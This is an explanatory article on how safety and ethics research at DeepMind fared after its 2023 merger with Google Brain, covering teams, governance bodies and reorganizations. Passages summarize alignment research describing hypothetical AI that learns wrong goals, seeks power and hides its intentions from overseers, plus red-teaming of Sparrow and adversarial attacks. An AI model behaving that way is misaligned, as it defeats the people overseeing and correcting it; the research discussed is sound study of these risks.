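# What happened to AI safety research at DeepMind after its 2023 merger with Google Brain

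## The two laboratories and the 2023 merger

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of general AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Google created the laboratory on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a team in its own research division. DeepMind had a reputation for taking the dangers of advanced AI seriously and had few products to ship, whereas the merged laboratory had a flagship model to build from its first day. People inside and outside the company have argued ever since about how this change affected the laboratory's research on safety and ethics.

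Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it up to the merger. Its goal was general AI, which most people then thought far-fetched. Google bought the company for £400 million, The Next Web reported. DeepMind made its name with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a score. Google DeepMind's own history lists two early landmarks, a program that taught itself 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, followed in 2020. Little of DeepMind's work reached customers, though one of its speech models became the voice of the Google Assistant. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that people at Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no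 direct use in products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed it among its "Other Bets", a category that also includes the driverless-car company Waymo, and DeepMind's founders had tried for years, without success, to win more independence.

Google Brain worked much more closely with Google's business than DeepMind did. It began in 2011 at X, Google's in-house workshop for speculative projects, to find out what modern AI could do for Google's products. The engineer Jeff Dean was among its founders. By 2023 it belonged to Google Research, and Dean led all of the company's AI research. Google uses Brain's methods to rank search results, place advertisements and translate text. In 2017 Brain's researchers invented the transformer, the network design used in almost every large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language). Although DeepMind also had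 language models by 2023, Google's first public chatbot, Bard, ran on LaMDA and PaLM, which Brain had built. The two groups were also rivals, which made it harder for either to influence the other's work.

### The "code red"

OpenAI, a much smaller company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks the New York Times reported that Google regarded the chatbot as a "code red" for its search business, since people might ask a chatbot their questions instead. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed the Times report and described a massive expansion of Google's efforts to catch up. The situation was somewhat embarrassing for Google because ChatGPT ran on Brain's transformer. It is unclear who first used the phrase "code red". Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, later denied having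 used it but, according to Fortune's *Google's search dominance made it complacent until now* (2023), did not deny that someone had.

On 2 February 2023, in Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023), Pichai told investors that the company would open its language models to the public "in the coming weeks and months", starting with LaMDA. An analyst asked how Google could do this without sacrificing quality or trust. Pichai answered that it would be careful, release some things as experiments or test versions, and scale up slowly, but that it also needed to be "iterating in public". On the same call, the company discussed its plan to cut about 12,000 jobs.

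Google had a second scare in April, when Samsung was reportedly considering making Microsoft's Bing the default search engine on its phones in place of Google, whose contract was worth about $3 billion a year. On 19 April, the day before the merger, Bloomberg reported complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms in its hurry to match ChatGPT. The complaints were about Google as a whole, so they are not evidence about DeepMind's safety teams. They do show that product pressure, meaning the demands that shipping and improving commercial products make on a laboratory's people, computing power and time, was already strong in the company that DeepMind was about to join more closely.

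### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai announced the merger in a note to staff, which Google published the same day. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, with the job of leading development of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and reported to Pichai rather than to Hassabis. It was a grander title with fewer people under it: two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would not oversee large teams. Dean was to head the company's most important technical projects in AI, and Pichai named the first, a series of powerful multimodal models, which work with images and sound as well as text. These became Gemini. (Neither man holds the same post now. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) covered the change of August 2026, in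 which Hassabis became chairman, Dean left to found a company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the running of the unit.)

Pichai and Hassabis both wrote about safety that day. Pichai gave it as a reason for the merger, saying the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis, in the letter to DeepMind's staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, treated it as part of the difficulty. He wrote that building general AI safely and responsibly meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, and that for this the laboratory needed "greater speed", closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. Safety had become a premise of an argument for going faster, which matters to readers who worry about racing. Hassabis may well have believed the argument, but neither he nor Pichai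 explained in these texts how the merger would make anything safer.

Hassabis's letter was more concrete about appointments. Eli Collins, a vice president of product, would join the senior leadership, and a new Scientific Board under Kavukcuoglu would oversee the direction of research. Hassabis did not mention a safety team or promise staff or computing power for safety work. The person in the letter most closely associated with safety was Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade and who was to help choose the board's members. These omissions may not mean much, because the letter went out on the day of the announcement and Hassabis told staff that the details for individual teams were still to come.

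Pichai initially left Google's existing "responsible AI" work in Google Research, along with quantum computing, health, climate and privacy, rather than moving it to the new unit. Google Research now reported to James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society. The announcement promised more responsible AI systems, but it placed the responsible AI staff in a different organization from the people who would build those systems. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced a further consolidation.

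In February 2023, eleven weeks before the merger, Alphabet's finance chief Ruth Porat said on an earnings call that the company would stop reporting DeepMind under Other Bets, a change often described as part of the merger. She explained that Alphabet moves a venture out of Other Bets only when it supports products and services within Google or Alphabet more broadly. In its *Form 10-Q* (2023), the quarterly filing to the US financial regulator, Alphabet gave the reason as DeepMind's "increasing collaboration" with the rest of the group and moved its costs to a category called unallocated corporate costs. The merger therefore looks less like a sudden break, since Alphabet was already describing DeepMind to investors as a supplier to its product businesses when the laboratory still had its own name and chief executive.

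The filing is less useful for tracing spending. The new category also includes philanthropy, legal costs and fines, and its $3.3 billion operating loss in the first quarter of 2023 included $2.5 billion from layoffs and office closures. Other Bets had also combined DeepMind with other ventures, so neither category's figures show what the laboratory spent or what share went to safety.

### Alignment, dangerous capabilities and ethics

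"Safety" at an AI company can refer to at least three kinds of work, and much of the disagreement about Google DeepMind comes from people using the word for different ones.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because training can reward only what somebody can measure. For instance, a chatbot trained on human ratings may learn to give answers that raters like instead of true ones. Alignment researchers look for better training signals, ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, and methods for understanding what happens inside a neural network.

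Testing for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do, regardless of what it tends to do. Testers give the model tasks related to, for example, breaking into computer networks, making a biological weapon or deceiving its overseers, and compare the results with a level the company has decided to treat as alarming. A polite and obedient model can still be dangerous by this measure, since it will use whatever dangerous skills it has for anyone who asks.

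Ethics research covers the social effects of AI and whose values AI should follow. Its questions include who loses work, which groups a model serves badly, what happens when people grow attached to a chatbot, and whether one set of values should govern a system people use in nearly every country. It draws on philosophy, law and the social sciences as much as on engineering.

The boundaries are unclear. Teaching a chatbot to refuse abusive requests can be classed as alignment research or as ordinary product quality work, so safety researchers are hard to count. Product pressure probably also affects the three kinds of work differently. Product teams may want some alignment methods because they make a chatbot more useful. Capability tests tend to fall in the weeks before a launch, when a delay is most disruptive. An ethics researcher may conclude that the company should not build the product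 at all, and product teams have no use for that finding.

### Two predictions

The pessimistic prediction appeared within hours on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. In the thread *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, one commenter wondered whether the merger would leave DeepMind's safety team "neutered or siloed", or whether Google would have the team make language models say nice things at the expense of work on preventing catastrophe. Another called the merger bad news for anyone who wanted more time or hoped to avoid a race. A third concluded from the tone of Hassabis's letter that Google had forced the merger on DeepMind, though the letter's word "thrilled" is weak evidence for that.

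These were guesses by outsiders, and the one about the safety team was a question rather than a forecast. It contained two separate fears. Safety work might lose people and computing power to Gemini, or it might continue in name while the same researchers moved to product work, such as refining how the chatbot declines a rude request. Team sizes would show the first change but not the second.

The optimistic prediction, mostly implicit in Pichai's word "more", was that Google would build more capable systems more safely because the best people and the biggest computers were in one place. In a June 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the laboratory, made a general point that supports this prediction, though he was not defending the merger. He argued that it is not enough for somebody in the world to know how to align an AI system. The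 managers of the companies that build such systems have to pick the right methods, and their staff need the practical skill to apply them. Before April 2023, a DeepMind researcher with a better way to train a chatbot would have had to persuade a rival group to use it on the models that Google meant to release. Afterwards, the researcher and the model were in the same unit. Researchers might also learn more from experiments on the strongest models than on small stand-ins.

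Much of the disagreement is about which group would influence the other once they worked closely together. If a safety team works closely enough with Gemini's developers to change how the model is trained, managers can also borrow its researchers when Gemini is late. Both predictions could be partly right, since alignment research could benefit from the merger while ethics research suffered.

A decline in safety work after April 2023 would not by itself show that the merger caused it. The code red and the accounting change both came before the merger, and DeepMind would have faced the same competition from OpenAI if it had stayed separate. Whatever the cause, six aspects of safety work could change: whom the safety teams report to, how many people they have, which questions they study, what they may publish, how much their findings affect a model's release, and what happens when staff object.

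## DeepMind's safety and ethics work before the merger

At the start of 2023, two teams in London, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, did most of DeepMind's technical work on the dangers of future AI. Together they had roughly 20 to 25 full-time staff in 2022, in a company of more than a thousand. The Strategy and Governance group, led by Allan Dafoe, worked on policy and helped develop tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepMind's ethics researchers studied the social harms of language models.

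Rohin Shah led the Alignment Team, whose members had a lot of freedom to choose their projects. To start one, a researcher had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) about as much as anything else the researcher could do, and then find enough colleagues to join. The project did not have to be useful for a product. The team ended up with many small projects, run by people who often disagreed about what the problem was.

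Scalable Alignment, led by Geoffrey Irving, had fewer and larger projects and ran them on the strongest language models DeepMind had. The team worried mainly that people who rate a model's answers miss subtle mistakes, and will miss more as the questions get harder. It wanted models to help by criticizing their own answers. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, the judge can pick the right answer without being able to work it out alone. But a model might win with reasons that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so the team wanted ways to check a model's explanations against its actual reasoning. The team recruited cognitive scientists as well as engineers, because much of this work depends on how people judge arguments.

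The alignment researchers had a fairly specific view of how AI development could go wrong, although DeepMind did not officially endorse it. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to come from larger versions of existing models, refined with human feedback. They thought training might reward the wrong behavior, or reward the right behavior and still produce a system with the wrong goal. Such a system could learn to plan, find that power helps with almost any plan, and hide its intentions from people who would otherwise correct it. The people in charge might not understand this in time. But the researchers thought AI developers could still cooperate to slow down or avoid AGI, which some of the field's pessimists ruled out.

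Some of the DeepMind alignment researchers' projects tried to build better-behaved models through debate and better feedback. Others tried to detect bad models by looking at the computations inside a network or testing what a model could do. The researchers were less confident than their OpenAI counterparts that the first approach would work by default, and they relied more on detection.

By spring 2022, the Alignment Team had already begun to drop some older topics, and its new projects included studying how large language models work internally. Mary Phuong was also leading tests for dangerous capabilities before the merger, in collaboration with other laboratories. So if Google DeepMind's safety researchers now spend their time on language models and capability tests, the merger cannot be the only reason.

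### From small test worlds to Sparrow

DeepMind's older safety research mostly used games and simulations. DeepMind's review of the year, *2017* (2017), already described its technical safety team as "established". That November, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presented eight tiny test worlds, each a grid of squares in which a program moves about and collects points. In four of them, the researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the program, that measured how well it did what a sensible person would want. In one world, a box blocks the way to the exit. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The program earns more points for taking the quicker route, and only the hidden score penalizes it for trapping the box.

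Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms on the eight worlds, and neither solved them satisfactorily. They anticipated the objection that it is unfair to judge a program by a score that isn't given to it, and answered, in essence, that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the score they provide. Fortune covered DeepMind's safety games that December under a headline about whether AI could "Break Free and Kill Us All", which overstated what such simple tests could show.

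If people are bad at writing down a score, a machine might learn the score from them instead. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, tested this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a number that would predict these choices. If it gives clip A a total reward of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

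exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If A scores two points higher than B, for instance, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the person's answers, and the robot is then trained by trial and error to increase the learned reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. It would be hard to write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand.

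The method works only if the person can tell which clip is better. Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues addressed this limit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan without experiments. They proposed using AI systems trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. For example, a user who wants a machine to write a fantasy novel would take far too long to read hundreds of drafts, but helper systems could summarize the plot, check the grammar and comment on the prose, and the user could judge from their reports. People would have to train the helpers in the same way, and an error in a helper's training could carry over to the system it helps to judge. Scalable Alignment later continued this work with models that criticize one another.

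*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined how systems can learn the wrong goal even when they receive the right reward throughout training. In its clearest example, a program had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, it shared its world with an expert that always visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the program followed that partner despite repeated penalties. It had learned to follow the other one, which earned the same reward in training as visiting the spheres in order. The program could still move around well, and a system that competently pursues a goal nobody wanted is more dangerous than one that merely breaks down in a new situation. However, a simulation like this is weak evidence about how often the problem will occur in large language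 models.

By 2022 DeepMind was applying its human-feedback work to chatbots. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot built on DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. The researchers gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. Some participants chose the best of several replies. Others tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, which gave the researchers examples for training a separate model to spot violations. Sparrow could also search the web and show the passage its answer relied on.

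Participants judged Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence it showed 78% of the time. When they tried to trick it into breaking a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for the model without this training. Glaese and colleagues also reported that Sparrow could still show social biases across its answers, even when no single answer broke a rule. Sparrow was alignment research that also produced a better chatbot, so DeepMind's safety researchers were already building something close to a product before the merger, and about two months before ChatGPT came out.

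The ethics researchers had already done some of the preparatory work. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor, Rauh and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, deliberate misuse, harms from talking to something that seems human, and harms to jobs and the environment. One conversational risk is that people may trust a human-sounding chatbot too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. The survey did not measure how common or serious the risks were. DeepMind published it in December 2021 alongside Gopher, its largest language model at the time. Weidinger and several other ethics researchers were later among Sparrow's authors, so the ethics and alignment staff worked on the same system in at least this case.

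### The ethics board and its successors

DeepMind's founders had also wanted formal limits on what Google could do with their technology. In January 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the purchase. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy a year later that the two sides had also agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. The founders may have accepted less money to get these terms. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not taken part in the negotiations, told The Guardian in 2017 that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

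It is unclear whether the board ever did anything. The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind about it repeatedly over three years and got one answer on the record. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was internal and confidential, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. A year later, a spokesperson said that outside experts still needed time to catch up on AI. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made many people worry about advanced AI, defended the silence, arguing that a board for long-term questions should be good rather than quick. His argument was fair in 2017 but would be less persuasive for a board that never became public.

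DeepMind's health division had a much more open arrangement. Its panel of outside reviewers, who included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, first met in June 2016. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder in charge of applied work, said they would be unpaid and free to criticize the company in public. They published an annual report in 2017, the same year Britain's data protection regulator criticized how a London hospital trust had shared patient records with DeepMind. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google, and the panel ended. This is probably the closest precedent for the 2023 merger, because a DeepMind team moved closer to Google's products and lost its independent reviewers.

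In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that it aimed to show engineers how to act on ethical principles and to help the public foresee and steer AI's effects on society. They led a staff of eight and planned to triple that within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The outside fellows who advised them included Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle and James Manyika, who later joined Google and by 2023 oversaw Google Research. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the unit was not the board promised in 2014. The unit could study problems and publish on them, while the promised board was to make sure that Google did not abuse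 the technology. The launch announcement did not give the unit or its fellows power to stop a project.

Google's own attempt at outside oversight went worse. In spring 2019 it announced an eight-member advisory council on AI, and employees and others objected to some of its members. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that Google dropped the council after just over a week, before any of its four planned meetings.

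Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were negotiating for a different legal structure. Google ended the talks in April 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders had suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. Under the new arrangement, the Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

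DeepMind also had its own review committee. The Next Web (2023) reported that the members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security specialists, engineers and policy staff, and that they could recommend changes to a line of research or ask for outside consultation. They met every two weeks to look at projects, papers and collaborations, according to *Reflections and lessons on sharing one of our greatest accomplishments with the world* (2023), a reworded copy of a DeepMind post. The original, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), used AlphaFold as its example of careful release. The committee worked alongside a set of Operating Principles, which DeepMind said also defined research and applications that the company refused to pursue.

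AlphaFold was an easy case for a review committee, because scientists badly wanted it and Google gave up little by releasing it. A better test of the committee would be a project it stopped or delayed against the wishes of the project's managers, but DeepMind has not published a list or count of such cases. The committee may have stopped several projects without the public knowing, since a company has reasons to keep that quiet, but outsiders cannot treat the committee's existence as evidence that it did.

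DeepMind's governance before the merger was therefore weaker than its reputation would suggest. By the end of 2021, the main bodies known to review its work consisted of its own staff or Google's executives. The founders had failed to get an independent board with power over AGI that the public could see working, so the merger could not take one away, though it could weaken the internal review committee.

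### Google Brain's record

Google Brain had also worked on safety before the merger, and one of the field's most influential early papers came largely from its researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) used the example of a cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might need more checking than its owner has time for, try something disastrous while exploring, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring habits from the office where it trained into a factory where they are dangerous. The paper helped to make safety a respectable subject for ordinary machine-learning researchers, and several of DeepMind's small test worlds correspond to problems on its list. But Dario Amodei left Google for OpenAI in 2016,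 Chris Olah followed later, and in 2021 both helped to found Anthropic, now one of Google DeepMind's main competitors.

Brain's researchers were also strong in security, the study of how an attacker can make an AI system fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that a network correctly classified as a panda and changed every pixel very slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied privacy by generating a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selecting 1,800 passages to which the model seemed to assign suspiciously high probability. About 600 were word-for-word copies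 from its training data, and some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Such work is useful to a company with products to protect, which may be partly why it did well at Brain.

Ethics researchers at Google had a much harder time. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google Research, the division that included Brain. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of ever-larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from the web. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work to meet the company's standard for publication. Gebru asked for several things, including the names of the paper's reviewers, and wrote that she would otherwise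 arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and also objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru has always said that Google fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its security rules and moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

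The two sides still disagree about what happened, so the case does not prove that Google punished a research finding, but it shows how exposed ethics researchers were when they studied the technology behind the company's products. Google already used language models in its search engine, so a paper on whether such models were too big concerned its business. DeepMind has no publicly known dispute of this kind from those years. This may be because its managers were more tolerant, or because DeepMind had so few products for its ethics researchers to criticize. If the second explanation is right, one would expect similar disputes after April 2023. Dean, who had defended Google's decision about the paper, became chief scientist of the merged unit.

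### Product pressure and influence before 2023

People who think the merger harmed DeepMind's safety work often assume that the laboratory had been sheltered from commerce until then, which is partly true. Sifted, which covers European technology companies, said DeepMind had operated largely independently until shortly before the merger, with Google's money and computers and the freedom to do speculative research, including on safety. Reuters (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors and reported that Hassabis's pursuit of advanced AI and desire for control had at times worked against Google's profit interests.

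Google had been asking DeepMind for a financial return for years. The Verge cited numerous reports of pressure on the laboratory to make money from its research. DeepMind made Android phone batteries last longer and cut energy use in Google's data centers. WaveNet, the speech model behind the Google Assistant's voice, was at first far too slow for consumer products, and DeepMind's researchers spent a year making it 1,000 times faster. DeepMind also had a chief business officer, and its health division supplied an app to hospitals.

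DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, which suggests that Alphabet was willing to fund it at a loss. In 2020 it reported a profit of about £44 million, after its income roughly tripled to £826 million. That income came from other Alphabet companies. Because Alphabet owned both the buyer and the seller, the amount paid is weak evidence of how much product work DeepMind's staff did.

There is little sign that commercial pressure reached the safety researchers. The Alignment Team chose its projects by their effect on existential risk, and the products DeepMind worked on, such as batteries and data-center cooling, did not require help from people who studied debate or goal misgeneralization. Chatbots would have changed that even without a merger. Hassabis told Time magazine in January 2023 that DeepMind might offer its chatbot Sparrow to a limited group of users that year, and the Scalable Alignment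 team was among those who knew the most about Sparrow.

It is harder to show that DeepMind's safety work was influential inside Google. The safety teams did have access to colleagues. More than 100 people attended a two-hour alignment workshop in 2022, and Scalable Alignment worked closely with the group that trained DeepMind's largest language models. The work had considerable influence outside the company. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using learning from human preferences, the method it had developed with DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who led much of DeepMind's work on it, had moved to OpenAI in 2021. ChatGPT, which caused Google's code red, was the first product to bring DeepMind's safety research to a mass public.

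Google built Bard, the chatbot it announced in February 2023, on Brain's LaMDA, while DeepMind's Sparrow remained a research project. Google may have had good reasons for this choice, since its engineers knew LaMDA and had already tested it with outside users. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published a comparison of the two systems or said whether Bard's developers consulted Sparrow's. It is also unknown how much computing power the alignment teams had, how large the ethics unit grew after 2017, and whether a safety finding ever delayed something that DeepMind's managers wanted to release.

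## Where the safety teams sit in the company

A team's chain of managers determines who approves its hiring, who can give it access to unreleased models and who can overrule its findings. Suppose testers at Google suspect that a new Gemini model could help somebody make a biological weapon. To test it, they need computing power, colleagues who know biology, and access to the model while its developers are still changing it. If the results are bad, the person who decides whether to delay the release may already have promised the chief executive a date.

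Safety researchers have good reason to want to sit near the developers. Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that developers probably have 100 constraints to satisfy at once, and that a safety change will affect the others in ways nobody anticipated. For instance, a fix that stops a model from explaining how to make poisons might also stop it from helping a student with chemistry homework. Researchers who work alongside the developers can learn this quickly and try something else, while those in another division may only hear weeks later that the developers dropped their fix.

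Sitting close to a model's developers makes a safety team less independent. If the manager who has to ship a model also decides its testers' budgets and promotions, the testers have a reason to go easy on it, and they may do so without noticing. Many companies address a similar problem in accounting by having their internal auditors report to a committee of the board instead of to the finance chief whose books they check. This arrangement is harder to copy in AI because a model under development, unlike last year's accounts, keeps changing while it is being checked, and often only its developers can explain the changes.

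At Google, the unit that builds a new model also approves its release. According to Google's February 2026 *Progress Report*, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while products that use the models go through separate reviews. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members only gives advice, mostly on long-term questions. Google's description of the forum does not list its members or mention a veto for the safety teams. A safety team outside Google DeepMind therefore has to get its findings to another division before anyone can act on them.

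### The breakup of the Responsible Innovation team

The first reorganization of 2024 involved a team outside Google DeepMind. Google's Responsible Innovation team, known internally as RESIN, checked projects across Google against the AI Principles, the ethical rules the company adopted in 2018 after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the team did more than 500 reviews the previous year, including one of the Bard chatbot. The team had about 30 people and belonged to the compliance office in global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy.

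In January 2024 Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, suddenly left that role, and Google split the team up. About 90% of its members moved to Trust and Safety, a department in the same division that mainly fights abuse of Google's services, and the other 10% stayed. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, left for Salesforce the same month. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said that making responsible innovation part of an established trust and safety program would strengthen it and extend it across the company. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* noted that he would not say how the reviews would work from then on, which was what worried employees.

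Ten percent of 30 is three people, who could hardly do 500 reviews a year alone. The colleagues who moved may have kept reviewing projects in their new department, and Google had hundreds of other staff working on AI oversight. The effect of breaking up RESIN is also easy to overstate, because most teams had never been required to consult it. Still, deciding whether a project is right to build is a different job from catching people who misuse a finished product. A department set up to catch misuse may gradually neglect those decisions, even if nobody intends it to.

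This case is weak evidence about DeepMind's own researchers, who were in a different part of the company. It is relevant mainly because RESIN had reviewed Google's first chatbot, and because Google moved a much larger team to global affairs in 2026, giving a similar reason.

### Moving closer to Gemini

In February 2024 Google DeepMind formed an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, which combined its existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers who specialized in generative AI. It was led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had also worked on safety at the driverless-car company Waymo. One new team would study the safety of AGI in the United States, near Google's headquarters, while Scalable Alignment continued to work on the same broad problem in London. Other teams would build safeguards into Gemini, and their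 early priorities included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and reducing bias. Google would not say how many people it planned to hire.

Google was under some pressure to show that it took safety seriously. Reporters had found that Gemini would write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election with the right prompt, and that month its image generator embarrassed the company by producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. Dragan gave a more principled reason for combining the teams, arguing that present-day harms and catastrophic risks do not have to compete for attention because the technical remedies often overlap. For example, a model that can accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be correct will give bad medical advice less often today and may be easier to supervise when it is much more capable.

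Dragan is probably right about the technology, but a manager in charge of both kinds of work still has to divide people's time between them. Users complain at once when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but few people outside the field notice if a study of how models might deceive their overseers starts a year late. She also kept her laboratory at Berkeley and split her time between the two jobs, which is a lot to ask of someone responsible for everything from child safety to AGI. She said the two sets of research complemented each other.

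In April 2024, Pichai moved all the remaining Google Research teams that built AI models into Google DeepMind. This would concentrate the work that needs the most computing power and give Google's product divisions one place to go for models. He also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as he wrote in a note to staff that Google published. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was spending more on testing. Pichai expected the two moves to clarify who was accountable for what and improve the flow of information between models, products and users.

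With this transfer, Pichai ended the separation between responsible AI staff and Gemini's developers that he had left in place at the merger, which suggests that the separation had not worked well. Google had also reorganized the teams in February 2021, two months after Timnit Gebru's departure, when it put its responsible AI work under a single executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilize the groups involved.

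Observers mostly accepted Google's reasoning. UKTN (2024), a British technology news site, described the aim as a more unified department that could efficiently bring safety research into development. Hassabis may also have wanted to be in charge of the people who shape the models' behavior, since he would be blamed for it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, he demanded and got more control after the trouble with the image generator.

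The obvious objection is that researchers whose job included criticizing Google's models now worked for the unit that built them. Gebru's case had shown that such criticism could end badly even when the critics worked in a research division. In the same note, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and that they should not use it "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He was writing about conduct at work in general and did not mention research findings in that passage, but an ethics researcher with new managers might reasonably have wondered whether criticizing Google's models counted as disruptive.

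### A laboratory with a product to run

When Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024, the laboratory supplied models for products run by others. In October it also took over the team behind the Gemini app. The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* interpreted this as an attempt to speed up Google's work on AI. Google DeepMind now did the research, trained the model and ran the consumer product, and the Responsible AI teams had colleagues whose job was to win users from ChatGPT.

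Hassabis also lost some of his authority over the unit. In June 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, reported that in this new senior post Kavukcuoglu would coordinate AI products across the company and report directly to Pichai. He therefore reported to Hassabis on the laboratory and to Pichai on products. He later moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and responsibility for Gemini moved with him. An engineer at the laboratory told Fortune that the company had been slowly shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis.

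Pichai completed the change on 5 August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting only to him. Kavukcuoglu now ran Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Hassabis became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), which left the laboratory without a chief executive of its own for the first time since 2010.

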